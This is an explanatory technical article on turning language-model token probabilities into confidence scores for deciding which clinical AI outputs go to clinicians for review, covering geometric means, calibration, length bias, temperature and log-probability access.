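# Token probabilities as a confidence signal for sending clinical AI outputs to clinicians

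## What token probabilities are and what routing a case to a clinician means

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time and computes a probability for each piece before writing it. Researchers are testing these models on clinical tasks such as proposing a diagnosis from a patient's history and test results, drafting an ultrasound report from dictated findings, and answering medical questions. Some of the output is wrong, and a clinician who has to check all of it may save little time. One proposed remedy is to turn the probabilities into a confidence score, accept the outputs that score high, and send the rest to a clinician. How well this works depends on what the probabilities measure.

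### How a language model writes a diagnosis

A token is a word or part of a word, and a model can write only tokens from a fixed list called its vocabulary. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) compared seven vocabularies, which ranged from 50,257 tokens for GPT-2, a 2019 model, to 262,145 for Google's Gemma 3. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss has a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens and uses about 1.3 tokens per word of ordinary English.

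Medical English takes more tokens per word than everyday English. Developers build vocabularies by merging strings of letters that often occur together, so common words stay whole and rare ones are split. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical knowledge representation enhancement in large language models through clinical tokens optimization*, note that conventional tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, frequently split medical terms. *MedEIR* (2025) gives examples from a text-search model's tokenizer, which splits "cirrhosis" into three tokens (ci, rr, hosis) and "acetaminophen" into five (ace, tam, ino, ph, en). A two-word diagnosis can therefore have five or six token probabilities.

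At each step the model takes the prompt and everything written so far, and computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. For gpt-oss that means 200,019 logits per step. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, works through a toy case in which the text so far is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary holds only "cat", "ball" and "car". Their logits are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which sum to 11.22, and the probabilities come out at 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. A lead of one point in the logits always makes a token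 about 2.7 times as probable as its rival.

Next the software picks one token. It can take the most probable one every time, or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text, and the model computes new logits. This loop runs until the model produces a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). For routing, the relevant token probability is the one the model gave to a token it wrote, given the prompt and everything written before that token.

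Suppose the prompt describes a patient with fever, pain in the upper right abdomen and gallstones on ultrasound, and the model writes "Acute cholecystitis", an inflammation of the gallbladder. With invented probabilities, the steps might look like this:

| Step | Token written | Token probability | Main alternatives at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acute | 0.80 | Chole (0.12) |
| 2 | chole | 0.60 | pancre (0.25), chol (0.10) |
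| 3 | cyst | 0.90 | doch (0.08) |
| 4 | itis | 0.99 | ectomy (0.005) |

The product of the four probabilities is 0.43. If the software sampled every token according to these probabilities, it would begin the answer with this exact wording in about 43% of runs. The generation-confidence score discussed here is the geometric mean of the same four numbers, about 0.81.

The four steps carry very different amounts of clinical information. Most of the uncertainty about the diagnosis is at step 2, where "pancre" would have led to pancreatitis and "chol" to cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts. The token at step 4 is almost certain whatever the patient has, because nearly any text that begins "Acute cholecyst" continues with "itis". The 0.12 at step 1 has little to do with medicine, because "Chole" would have begun the answer "Cholecystitis", the same diagnosis without the adjective.

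### The routing rule

Software computes a score s for each model output and compares it with a threshold t set in advance. If s is at or above t, the system accepts the output without review. If s is below t, the system defers the output, meaning that a clinician reviews it.

Every output then has one of four outcomes. An accepted output may be correct, which is the aim, or wrong, and the error goes unchecked. A deferred output may be wrong, which gives the clinician a chance to catch the error, or correct, in which case the review takes the clinician's time without changing the answer. A higher threshold defers more of both correct and wrong outputs, so fewer errors go unchecked but the clinician has more to read.

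Deferral was used with other kinds of models before it was applied to language models. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of models that read brain scans, cites earlier work in mammography in which a model handled the cases where its confidence was high and radiologists read the rest. When a model's output is text, there is more choice about what to route.

A system can route the whole case to a clinician. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, built a diagnostic agent, a language model that questions a simulated patient, requests examination and test results, and submits one diagnosis. In their simulated workflow, the agent handled high-scoring cases alone and the remaining patients went to a clinician. The score applies only to the few words of the diagnosis, but the routing decision covers everything that follows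 from that diagnosis.

A system can also route a whole document, such as a radiology report, on a single score, but that score then covers many separate statements. *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) scores reports by comparing several generated versions instead of using token probabilities, but the same problem applies. A report-level value "can obscure variations in certainty across multiple facts", so the paper also scores each sentence separately.

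A system can also route individual passages within a draft that a clinician reads anyway. *UltraReporter for transforming spoken diagnostic cues into structured ultrasound reports* describes software that compares each token's probability with a safety threshold, particularly for measurements, anatomical locations and descriptions of disease. The software highlights any segment that falls below the threshold and requires the physician to verify it. The physician still reads the whole report, but may read a wrong passage less carefully if it isn't highlighted.

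### Ranking and calibration in ten outputs

Judging whether a score is useful for routing involves two questions, which can have different answers. The table below shows ten invented outputs, seven correct and three wrong, each with two different scores.

| Output | Correct? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 4 | No | 0.93 | 0.95 |
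| 5 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 6 | Yes | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 7 | Yes | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 8 | No | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 9 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 10 | No | 0.62 | 0.93 |

With Score A and a threshold of 0.90, the system accepts outputs 1 to 5 and defers the other five. Coverage, the share of outputs accepted without review, is 50%. Retained accuracy, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, is 80% (four of five), compared with 70% if the system accepted everything. At a threshold of 0.95, coverage drops to 30% and retained accuracy rises to 100%, but the clinician now reviews seven outputs, four of which were correct. A stricter threshold does not always raise retained accuracy. It is 86% (six of seven) at 0.80 but only 80% at 0.90, because output 4, which is wrong, scores higher than several correct outputs.

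Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct outputs above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Seven correct and three wrong outputs make 21 pairs. Score A ranks the correct output higher in 16 of them, for an AUROC of 16/21, or 0.76. In the other five pairs, wrong output 4 scores above correct outputs 5, 6, 7 and 9, and wrong output 8 scores above correct output 9. Score B ranks all 21 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1.

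A score is calibrated if it matches the actual rate of correctness, so 80% of the outputs scored 0.8 should be right. Score A is overconfident because it averages 0.86 on outputs that are right 70% of the time. Score B is worse, averaging 0.97, and the three outputs it scores between 0.93 and 0.95 are all wrong. A hospital that read Score B as the chance of being right and set a threshold of 0.90 would accept all ten outputs, including the three errors. A threshold of 0.96 would accept exactly the seven correct outputs, because Score B ranks them all above the wrong ones despite being poorly calibrated.

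If 70% of outputs are correct, a score of 0.70 for every output would match the overall rate of correctness exactly, but it would be useless for routing because it wouldn't help decide which outputs to send to a clinician.

Ten outputs are too few to check calibration at each score level. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) measured calibration on about 2,500 exam questions in two ways. Adaptive calibration error sorts the outputs into groups with similar scores and averages the gap between score and accuracy across the groups. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting a correct output as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. In the table, Score A has a Brier score of 0.20 and the constant 0.70 has 0.21. Score B ranks the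 outputs perfectly but has the worst Brier score, 0.27, because a wrong output with a score of 0.95 adds a large squared difference. Choosing by Brier score alone would therefore rule out the best score for routing.

For routing alone, discrimination matters more than calibration. A developer can use cases with known answers to choose a suitable threshold, even if the scores are inflated. Calibration becomes important when a clinician sees the score and takes it literally, or when conditions change after the developer sets the threshold. Zhang and colleagues created such a change by withholding the medical history from the simulated patient, who then gave unreliable answers. The agent's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. The generation-confidence score still ranked correct diagnoses above wrong ones about as well as before, but its values changed little, and in pneumonia they rose while accuracy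 fell. In that situation, an old threshold can let through many more errors without a clear drop in the scores.

### Why developers want a single-pass score

Token probabilities are attractive mainly because they take little extra computation. A model already computes them to generate text, so turning them into a confidence score takes only some arithmetic. Bentegeac and colleagues describe earlier methods that had another language model analyse the answers, or asked the same question dozens of times to get one confidence estimate, and they judge these impractical in a clinic. Zhang and colleagues ran each case five times to measure run-to-run consistency, which is how closely the answers to the same case agree in meaning. This took about five times as many tokens as a single run. For an agent that interviews a patient and orders tests, each run repeats the whole encounter.

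Computing the score also requires no labelled cases, meaning cases for which someone has established the right answer. *Answer or Defer?* reviews deferral methods from clinical imaging that fit their score on data similar to the data the model will process in use, which a hospital may not have. Anyone with access to the token probabilities can compute their geometric mean right away. But choosing a sensible threshold and measuring retained accuracy both require labelled cases.

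The score is useful only if it tracks correctness, and the way models learn doesn't guarantee that it does. Krishnamurthy explains that in the main phase of training, developers adjust a model to give higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a huge collection of text. This favours true statements only to the extent that the collection contains them. Later training shifts the probabilities towards answers that people rated well. Krishnamurthy defines hallucination, the usual name for a model's fabrications, as a false claim to which the model gives high probability. He also describes how an early mistake carries forward, because every later token depends on the text that contains it. If the patient in the example had pancreatitis, "cyst" and "itis" would still have followed "chole" with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99, and would have raised the average.

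There is also good reason to expect some connection between token probability and correctness. Bentegeac and colleagues found that on multiple-choice medical questions, nearly all the probability was often on one option when the model answered correctly, but it was frequently spread over several when the model was wrong. They suggest that the probability spreads out when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. But a letter from A to E is one token with few alternatives, while a written diagnosis or report has many tokens and many acceptable wordings. Zhang and colleagues, who computed the score on free text, warn that it may reflect "local fluency or model preference". Studies therefore need to test whether high-scoring clinical outputs are right more often than low-scoring ones, and by enough that clinicians can safely leave the high-scoring ones unread.

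## How the geometric mean turns token probabilities into one score

The generation-confidence score of 0.81 for "Acute cholecystitis" is the geometric mean of its four token probabilities (0.80, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99). Other ways of combining them give different scores, and the choice of method matters most when an output is long and only one of its tokens carries the clinical risk.

### The formula

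A model's probability for a whole output is the product of its token probabilities. This follows from the chain rule of probability: the chance of writing "Acute" and then "chole" is the chance of "Acute" times the chance of "chole" once "Acute" is there. For an output of k tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the product is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

The geometric mean is the kth root of P. Logarithms turn the product into a sum and the root into a division, so the same number has a second form:

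s = P^(1/k) = exp[(1/k) Σ ln pᵢ]

*LUMOS* (2026), a paper on tracing what a model knows back to its training data, gives both forms. Software uses the second because it usually receives log-probabilities and because a product of many small numbers can become too small for a computer to store. For "Acute cholecystitis", the logarithms are −0.22, −0.51, −0.11 and −0.01. They sum to −0.85 and average −0.21, so the geometric mean is exp(−0.21), or 0.81. Four tokens with a probability of 0.81 each would have the same product, 0.43, as the four actual tokens.

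The reciprocal of the score, 1/s, is the perplexity, a standard measure in language modelling. A model that chose evenly among N tokens at every step would give each a probability of 1/N and have a perplexity of N. The perplexity of "Acute cholecystitis" is 1.24, slightly above the minimum of 1, which occurs when every token has a probability of 1.

The same score appears under several names. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) calls it length-normalized sequence probability. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) uses the average log-probability without the final exponential and calls it Chow-Average. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) uses "perplexity" for the negative of that average, which is strictly the logarithm of perplexity. All of these put outputs in the same order of confidence, so a test of how well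 one ranks outputs also applies to the others. A threshold set on one scale has to be converted before it works on another.

The score also depends on which tokens are averaged. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the geometric mean of the answer tokens only to decide which factual answers to show. Suppose the gallbladder output began with "The most likely diagnosis is", adding five tokens with a probability of 0.99 each. Averaging over all nine tokens would raise the score from 0.81 to 0.90, even though the probabilities of the diagnosis tokens had not changed.

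### Why the plain product penalizes length

The product P is a poor confidence score for outputs of different lengths because every added token multiplies it by a number below 1. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the product is 0.90 for 10 tokens, 0.67 for 40 and 0.13 for 200. A threshold of 0.5 would defer every such output of 69 tokens or more, regardless of its content. The geometric mean is 0.99 in each case.

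Researchers in machine translation ran into this problem before language models reached clinics. Vashurin and colleagues trace it to Murray and Chiang's 2018 work on translation models that gave disproportionately low probabilities to longer sentences. A short, incomplete translation could therefore receive a higher probability than a full one. The usual remedy was length normalization, or dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens. By 2020 researchers were also using this per-token average to measure confidence in a finished translation.

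Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, gave a more general reason for dividing by length. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible outputs, can be higher for long sequences than for short ones because each further token can add uncertainty. They therefore divided all their measures by length to get uncertainty per token, and tested them on translation and speech recognition. Later methods for language models adopted the length-normalized score, according to *MARS* (Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024).

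Long outputs still tend to get the lowest scores when the product is rescaled. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, kept the total log-probability, capped the most extreme 2% of values and rescaled the rest to a range from 0 to 1. With this method, each score also depends on the other answers in the test set, so a hospital would need a fixed reference set before it could score an output for a new patient.

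### Whether dividing by length removes the bias

Gupta and colleagues tested both scores in a cascade, where a small model answers first and software passes low-scoring cases to a larger one. Clinical routing uses the same rule but passes those cases to a clinician. When the small model translated French into English, with the product as the score, the software passed on mostly long outputs. The geometric mean over-corrected for length, so the software passed on mostly short ones.

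They also found that the average token probability rose with position in the output. This likely explains why longer outputs had higher averages, since they contain more of the high-probability later tokens.

Over-correcting for length made deferral less effective in the French-to-English test. Gupta and colleagues plotted the quality of the final translations against the share of cases the cascade deferred, and measured the area under the curve. Deferring by the geometric mean gave an area 1% smaller than deferring at random, while the product gave one 3% larger. This was partly because the longest translations often contained repeated text, so length was a real sign of poor quality. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the geometric mean was 4% better than random and the product was 13% worse.

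Vashurin and colleagues measured length bias on eight translation datasets, one news summarization dataset and one dataset of school mathematics problems. They drew 2,000 examples from each and fitted a straight line to uncertainty against output length. With Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, total uncertainty rose with length in all three kinds of task, while uncertainty per token fell. For German-to-English translation, the per-token line was about a sixth as steep as the line for the total, so dividing by length removed most of the bias. For news summaries, the per-token line was nearly twice as steep as the line for the total. Longer summaries were slightly more faithful to their articles, which may justify a small part of that slope. In mathematics, longer answers were less accurate, even though their uncertainty per token was lower.

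If clinical text follows the same pattern, a single threshold would defer too many short outputs and too few long ones. A hospital that routes both one-line diagnoses and full reports would need to check each type separately.

Normalization has caused similar problems elsewhere. *LBR* (2026) studies language models that recommend products by writing out their titles, and reports that dividing by length inflates the scores of long titles with many uninformative tokens. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested normalization on models that answer questions about images. Accuracy improved when the correct option was shorter and worsened when it was longer, with little or no average gain. Both papers divide the log of the product by length raised to a power α, so α = 0 leaves it unchanged and α = 1 gives the log of the geometric mean.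 Intermediate values are possible, but someone has to choose α for each task.

The choice between normalized and raw probabilities may hardly matter for short answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) found only minor, inconsistent differences between the two on short answers about images. The normalized version of its method did best on long-form text.

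Vashurin and colleagues correct for length by fitting a line that predicts uncertainty from length, subtracting the prediction from each output's uncertainty, and using the remainder as the new score. Where quality also changes with length, they fit another line to labelled examples and add that trend back. They measured how well the scores rank outputs with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. On the mathematics problems, the correction raised the ratio for perplexity from 0.30 to 0.38 with Llama and from 0.25 to 0.36 with Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. On summaries, the average gain was only about 0.01. The correction assumes a straight-line relationship with length, and for clinical text it would probably need labelled cases, which the geometric mean does not.

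The way researchers grade answers can hide or exaggerate length bias. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight uncertainty measures using seven ways of deciding whether an answer was correct. Grading methods that count the words an answer shares with a reference answer tend to favour short answers, so a confidence score that also favours short answers looks better than it is. Under such grading, answer length alone was competitive with uncertainty measures, but length came last when another language model graded the answers. The language-model graders also agreed best with human labels on 450 answers. A study that grades free-text diagnoses by word overlap could therefore report a misleading AUROC for any score that depends on length.

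### One uncertain dose among forty tokens

Suppose a model writes a medication instruction of 40 tokens. It gives the token that states the dose a probability of 0.30 and each of the other 39 a probability of 0.99. The product of these probabilities is 0.20, and their geometric mean is 0.96. If the instruction had only 10 tokens, with the same dose token at 0.30 and the other nine at 0.99, the geometric mean would be 0.88. The model is equally uncertain about the dose in both cases, but the longer instruction gets a higher score because it has more high-probability tokens.

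With a threshold of 0.90, a system would defer the short instruction and accept the long one. For the score to fall below the threshold, the dose token's probability would have to be below about 0.38 in the short version and below about 0.02 in the long one.

The table compares other ways of combining the same probabilities. Calculating entropy also requires probabilities for the tokens the model did not write. We assume that the remaining 0.70 at the dose step is split evenly among seven other doses, and that the remaining 0.01 at every other step goes to one alternative. The last row gives the dose token 80% of the importance and divides the rest equally among the other tokens.

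| Score | 40 tokens | 10 tokens | Mainly sensitive to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.20 | 0.27 | Length and every uncertain token |
| Geometric mean | 0.96 | 0.88 | The typical token, and very improbable ones |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.97 | 0.92 | The typical token |
| Minimum token probability | 0.30 | 0.30 | The single least probable token |
| Mean entropy (higher is less certain) | 0.10 | 0.25 | How widely probability spreads at each step |
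| Relevance-weighted geometric mean | 0.60 | 0.58 | The tokens that carry most weight |

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by their number. It is close to the geometric mean in this example, but the two differ more when a token is very improbable. If the dose token had a probability of 0.001, the arithmetic mean of the long instruction would fall only from 0.973 to 0.965, while the geometric mean would fall from 0.96 to 0.83. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit as the probability approaches zero, so one very improbable token can lower the geometric mean substantially.

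Gupta and colleagues object that an average can hide a highly uncertain token. Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025), who built a system for customer-support staff at a bank, object in *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* that one unusual word can pull the whole score down. Both can happen, because the effect depends on how low the token's probability is. Among 39 easy tokens, one at 0.30 barely changes the score, while one at 0.001 lowers it noticeably. The formula doesn't distinguish between an uncertain dose and a rare synonym for "tablet".

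Taking the minimum avoids dilution, and some evidence favours it. Bouchard and colleagues tested five models on programming problems in Python, Java and SQL. The minimum token probability had a higher AUROC than the geometric mean in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. The widest gap was for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python, where the minimum reached 0.76 and the geometric mean 0.58. In code, as in the medication instruction, one wrong token can spoil an otherwise correct output. But clinical prose allows more harmless choices of wording, and any of them can lower the minimum. The minimum also brings back a length bias, because a longer text has more chances to include an unlikely word. In their translation test, Gupta and colleagues found that using the minimum again tended to defer longer outputs.

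The minimum is the lowest quantile of an output's token probabilities, and other quantiles can also serve as scores. Gupta and colleagues tried several, such as the value that 40% of the tokens fall below. No single quantile worked well on every task. A small network trained on many quantiles was more consistent, but training it required examples with known outcomes.

Mean entropy uses the whole probability distribution at each step, while the other scores use only the probability of the token the model wrote. It therefore doesn't depend on which dose the model chose. If the software had drawn one of the doses with a probability of 0.10, the entropy would be the same, but the geometric mean would fall from 0.96 to 0.93. Like the geometric mean, mean entropy dilutes uncertainty about the dose in a long instruction. Bouchard and colleagues calculated the entropy over the few most probable tokens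 at each position and used the highest value instead of the average. Among the scores that need only one run of the model, this score had the highest AUROC in 12 of the 15 combinations.

Weighting tokens by relevance tries to give the dose its proper importance. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, show that most token-based scores follow one recipe: transform each probability, multiply it by a weight, combine the results and transform the total. The geometric mean gives each of the k tokens a weight of 1/k. MARS, the method of Bakman and colleagues, gives token i the weight

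wᵢ = 1/(2k) + uᵢ/2

where uᵢ is the token's importance and all the importances add up to 1. Half of the total weight is thus equal for all tokens and half depends on meaning. With an importance of 0.8, the dose token has a weight of 0.41 in the long instruction, compared with 0.025 in the plain geometric mean. Its weight can never fall below 0.4, however long the text becomes.

Bakman and colleagues measure each phrase's importance by removing phrases from the answer one at a time and using a separate model to estimate whether the shortened answer still matches the original. A phrase gets a high importance if the answer no longer matches without it. For example, if the question is which planet is known as the Red Planet and the answer is "Mars is known as the Red Planet", "Mars" matters most. They then train a smaller model, with 110 million parameters, to find the phrases and their importances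 in one pass. They report better uncertainty estimates across five language models and three question-answering datasets, and on medical questions.

Weighting helps only if the weights are right. If the importance model put all its weight on the drug's name and none on the dose, the long instruction would score 0.98, higher than with the plain geometric mean. A question such as "What should this patient take?" could easily produce that error. A system can also flag the dose token directly, without averaging.

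### Why the score is not the chance of being right

The product P is the probability of one exact wording, but a clinician wants to know whether the statement is true. A correct diagnosis can be worded in several ways, and the model splits the probability among them.

Suppose a patient has had a heart attack. The model assigns a probability of 0.35 to "myocardial infarction", 0.30 to "heart attack", 0.25 to "acute MI" and 0.10 to a wrong diagnosis. The three correct wordings total 0.90, but the most probable one has only 0.35. If that wording takes four tokens, the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 0.77. For another patient, the same model assigns a probability of 0.80 to "pulmonary embolism", a clot in the lung, and is wrong. If that answer also takes four tokens, it scores 0.95. A threshold of 0.90 would therefore defer the correct diagnosis and accept the wrong one.

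The geometric mean is not the probability of the wording either. For the heart-attack patient, the four possible answers score 0.77, 0.74, 0.71 and 0.56. These scores add up to 2.78, but the probabilities of competing answers cannot add up to more than 1. The wrong diagnosis scores 0.56 although its probability is only 0.10. Bakman and colleagues note that the length-normalized score "does not correspond to an actual probability distribution".

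Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, tried to allow for multiple good answers by using the 100 most probable outputs they could find for each input. One of their scores divides the probability of the best output by that of a lower-ranked one. Another rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, then adds up their squares. A model that puts most of its probability on a small group of outputs gets a high score even if no single output dominates. These scores tracked output quality better than earlier methods on six of nine datasets with BART, an older and much smaller language model, and on four of nine with the similarly small Flan-T5. They did less well on summaries, where a hundred outputs may not cover all the good ones. Producing the extra outputs also loses much of the saving in computation that makes the geometric mean attractive.

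Counting all the wordings still would not help when the model gives a false statement a higher probability than the true one. In the medication example, suppose the patient's kidneys are failing and the usual adult dose is too high. If the model gives the usual dose a probability of 0.95 and the correct, lower dose 0.04, the 40-token instruction scores 0.99 with the wrong dose and 0.91 with the right one. Flores and colleagues found errors of this kind when Flan-T5 translated from Filipino. The model was confident in some translations that were missing a few key terms, which changed the meaning of the sentence.

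## Which probabilities are available and what changes them

Every score described so far requires the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, and several leading commercial models do not return them. Even when a hospital can get them, the score depends on the temperature setting, the point at which the software reads the probabilities, and the part of the output over which it averages them.

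### Commercial models in late 2026

Hospital software usually reaches a commercial model through an API, an interface that takes a prompt and returns text, along with log-probabilities if the application requests them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a developer guide current in late November 2026, an application can request log-probabilities only when it sets "reasoning effort" to "none". This setting controls how much the model writes to work through a problem before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" option, so they cannot provide log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can provide them, but only with reasoning turned off.

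Developers had trouble getting log-probabilities from the previous generation even with reasoning switched off. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users got them for the written tokens from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but often got a server error when they requested two or more alternatives at each step. Those alternatives are necessary for calculating entropy, but not the geometric mean. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user wanted a confidence score for classification labels and got an empty list whenever he required a set output format. Clinical software often needs a set format to file the diagnosis in the right field.

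Google added log-probabilities to Vertex AI, its cloud service, in July 2025. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, suggested using them to flag cases for human review when the two most probable labels were close in probability. Access then proved unreliable. Users in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* found that requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash worked one day and failed the next, and users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported the same problem with later models. When a developer, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, the reply on Google's forum was that it was intended and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities.

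Anthropic offers an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both log-probability settings as ignored and notes that the interface ignores most unsupported settings without an error message. Routing software could therefore switch to Claude and keep running without any scores, so it should defer every output that arrives without a score.

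| Model | Log-probabilities | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Reasoning cannot be switched off |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | With reasoning off | No score for answers that use reasoning |
| Gemini 3.X | No | Google withdrew them |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, according to J_Kvt | Access has stopped without notice before |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No | No error message |
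| Open-weight model on a hospital server | Yes | The hospital has to run the model |

### Open-weight models inside a hospital

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines because the developer publishes the model's parameters. The hospital can then read every logit, and a vendor cannot withdraw access to the log-probabilities. Zhang and colleagues ran four open-weight models this way, and the best came within 0.7 percentage points of GPT-5.2's diagnostic accuracy. They also cite version stability as a reason for local deployment.

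The serving software, which runs the model and returns its output, still limits how many probabilities a site can get. vLLM, a widely used open-source program, returns up to 20 alternatives per token by default. A site can raise this limit to the whole vocabulary, but running time grows almost in proportion to the number requested, according to an answer in *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?* For gpt-oss, the whole vocabulary would be about 200,000 values at every step. A site that uses the geometric mean needs only one value per step, so it avoids this slowdown.

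### Temperature and truncation

Temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before applying softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature (T) of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature widens the gaps between logits and pushes the top token's probability towards 1. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) equivalently describes temperature scaling as raising each probability to the power 1/T, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

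The table applies this to "Acute cholecystitis", showing the three main options at the second step and the geometric mean for the whole diagnosis. We assume that, at each step, any probability not listed in the original example belongs to one other token.

| Temperature | chole | pancre | chol | Score for the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
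| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.01 | below 0.001 | 0.997 |

With a threshold of 0.90, a system that uses the probabilities after this step would defer the diagnosis at a temperature of 1 and accept it at 0.5, even though the patient, the model and the words are the same. At a temperature of 0, the software takes the top token each time, so every output would score 1 and the score would be useless.

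Truncation also raises the probabilities of the tokens it keeps. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to more than p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With top-p at 0.8, only "chole" and "pancre" remain at the second step, and the probability of "chole" rises from 0.60 to 0.71. With top-p at 0.5, only "chole" remains, and its probability becomes 1.

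By default, vLLM computes log-probabilities from the raw logits, before temperature or truncation, according to an answer in *How to get probs directly*. vLLM also has a mode called processed_logprobs that returns the values after both steps, although an answer in *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text, how to calculate* describes such values as planned but not yet available. A site can check its installation by requesting the same one-word answer at temperatures of 1 and 0.2. If the returned probability changes, the software calculates it after applying temperature.

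Even raw values depend on temperature indirectly, because temperature affects which tokens the software picks. At a low temperature it rarely picks an improbable token, so average scores rise. To test whether accuracy rises too, Zenn and Geiping compared eight ways of choosing tokens, with several settings for each, on six sets of problems that included MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Changing a setting almost always produced text with a higher total probability, but it did not reliably produce more correct answers. A site that lowers the temperature but keeps its old threshold may therefore accept more outputs without any gain in accuracy.

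Zenn and Geiping found that, within one dataset and with fixed settings, more probable answers were usually correct more often. The link was strong in mathematics and weaker on MedQA. Among repeated answers to the same question, probability was a poor guide to which was right. Probability is therefore better suited to routing than to picking the best of several drafts, because routing compares different patients under the same settings.

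### Choosing which tokens to score

A clinical output may contain reasoning, a diagnosis, an explanation and template text such as field names and standard headings. The model has almost no choice about template text, so its token probabilities are close to 1. If the diagnosis has k tokens and a geometric mean of s, and the template adds m tokens with probabilities close to 1, the score for the whole output is roughly

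s^(k/(k+m))

Suppose the four tokens of "Acute cholecystitis" have a geometric mean probability of 0.81. Adding 30 template tokens from a form, each with a probability of 0.999, raises this score to 0.97. The same template raises the score of a much less certain four-token diagnosis from 0.50 to 0.92. A threshold of 0.90 would defer both diagnoses if they were scored alone, but it accepts both when the whole form is scored.

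Because forms vary in length, including the template tokens in the score can change how outputs rank. With 120 template tokens instead of 30, the less certain diagnosis scores 0.977, above the more certain one at 0.974. If every output had the same template and a diagnosis of the same length, the ranking would not change, and a site could simply raise its threshold. Scoring only the diagnosis avoids the problem, as long as the software can find where the diagnosis begins and ends.

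When the possible answers form a fixed list, a site can score each option. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, did this with a model that reads medical images and writes its answer as text. They added up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each candidate answer, converted each total back into a probability, and divided it by the sum over all candidates. If the products for cholecystitis, pancreatitis and cholangitis were 0.43, 0.18 and 0.07, the recovered probabilities would be 0.63, 0.26 and 0.10. Unlike geometric means, these values add up to 1, apart from rounding, so a higher value for one answer lowers the others. However, they bring back the product's bias against longer answers, and calculating them requires probabilities for text the model never wrote.

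The recovered probabilities were poorly calibrated. Tang and Chen then trained a second version of the model, on the same images, to output a probability for each candidate directly. From the first version to the second, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.26 to 0.08 for classifying images, from 0.30 to 0.01 for findings on chest X-rays, from 0.42 to 0.04 for counting blood cells, and from 0.13 to 0.09 for measurements from heart and eye images. The second version also had an extra trained component and more training signal per image, so the change of output format may not explain the whole improvement.

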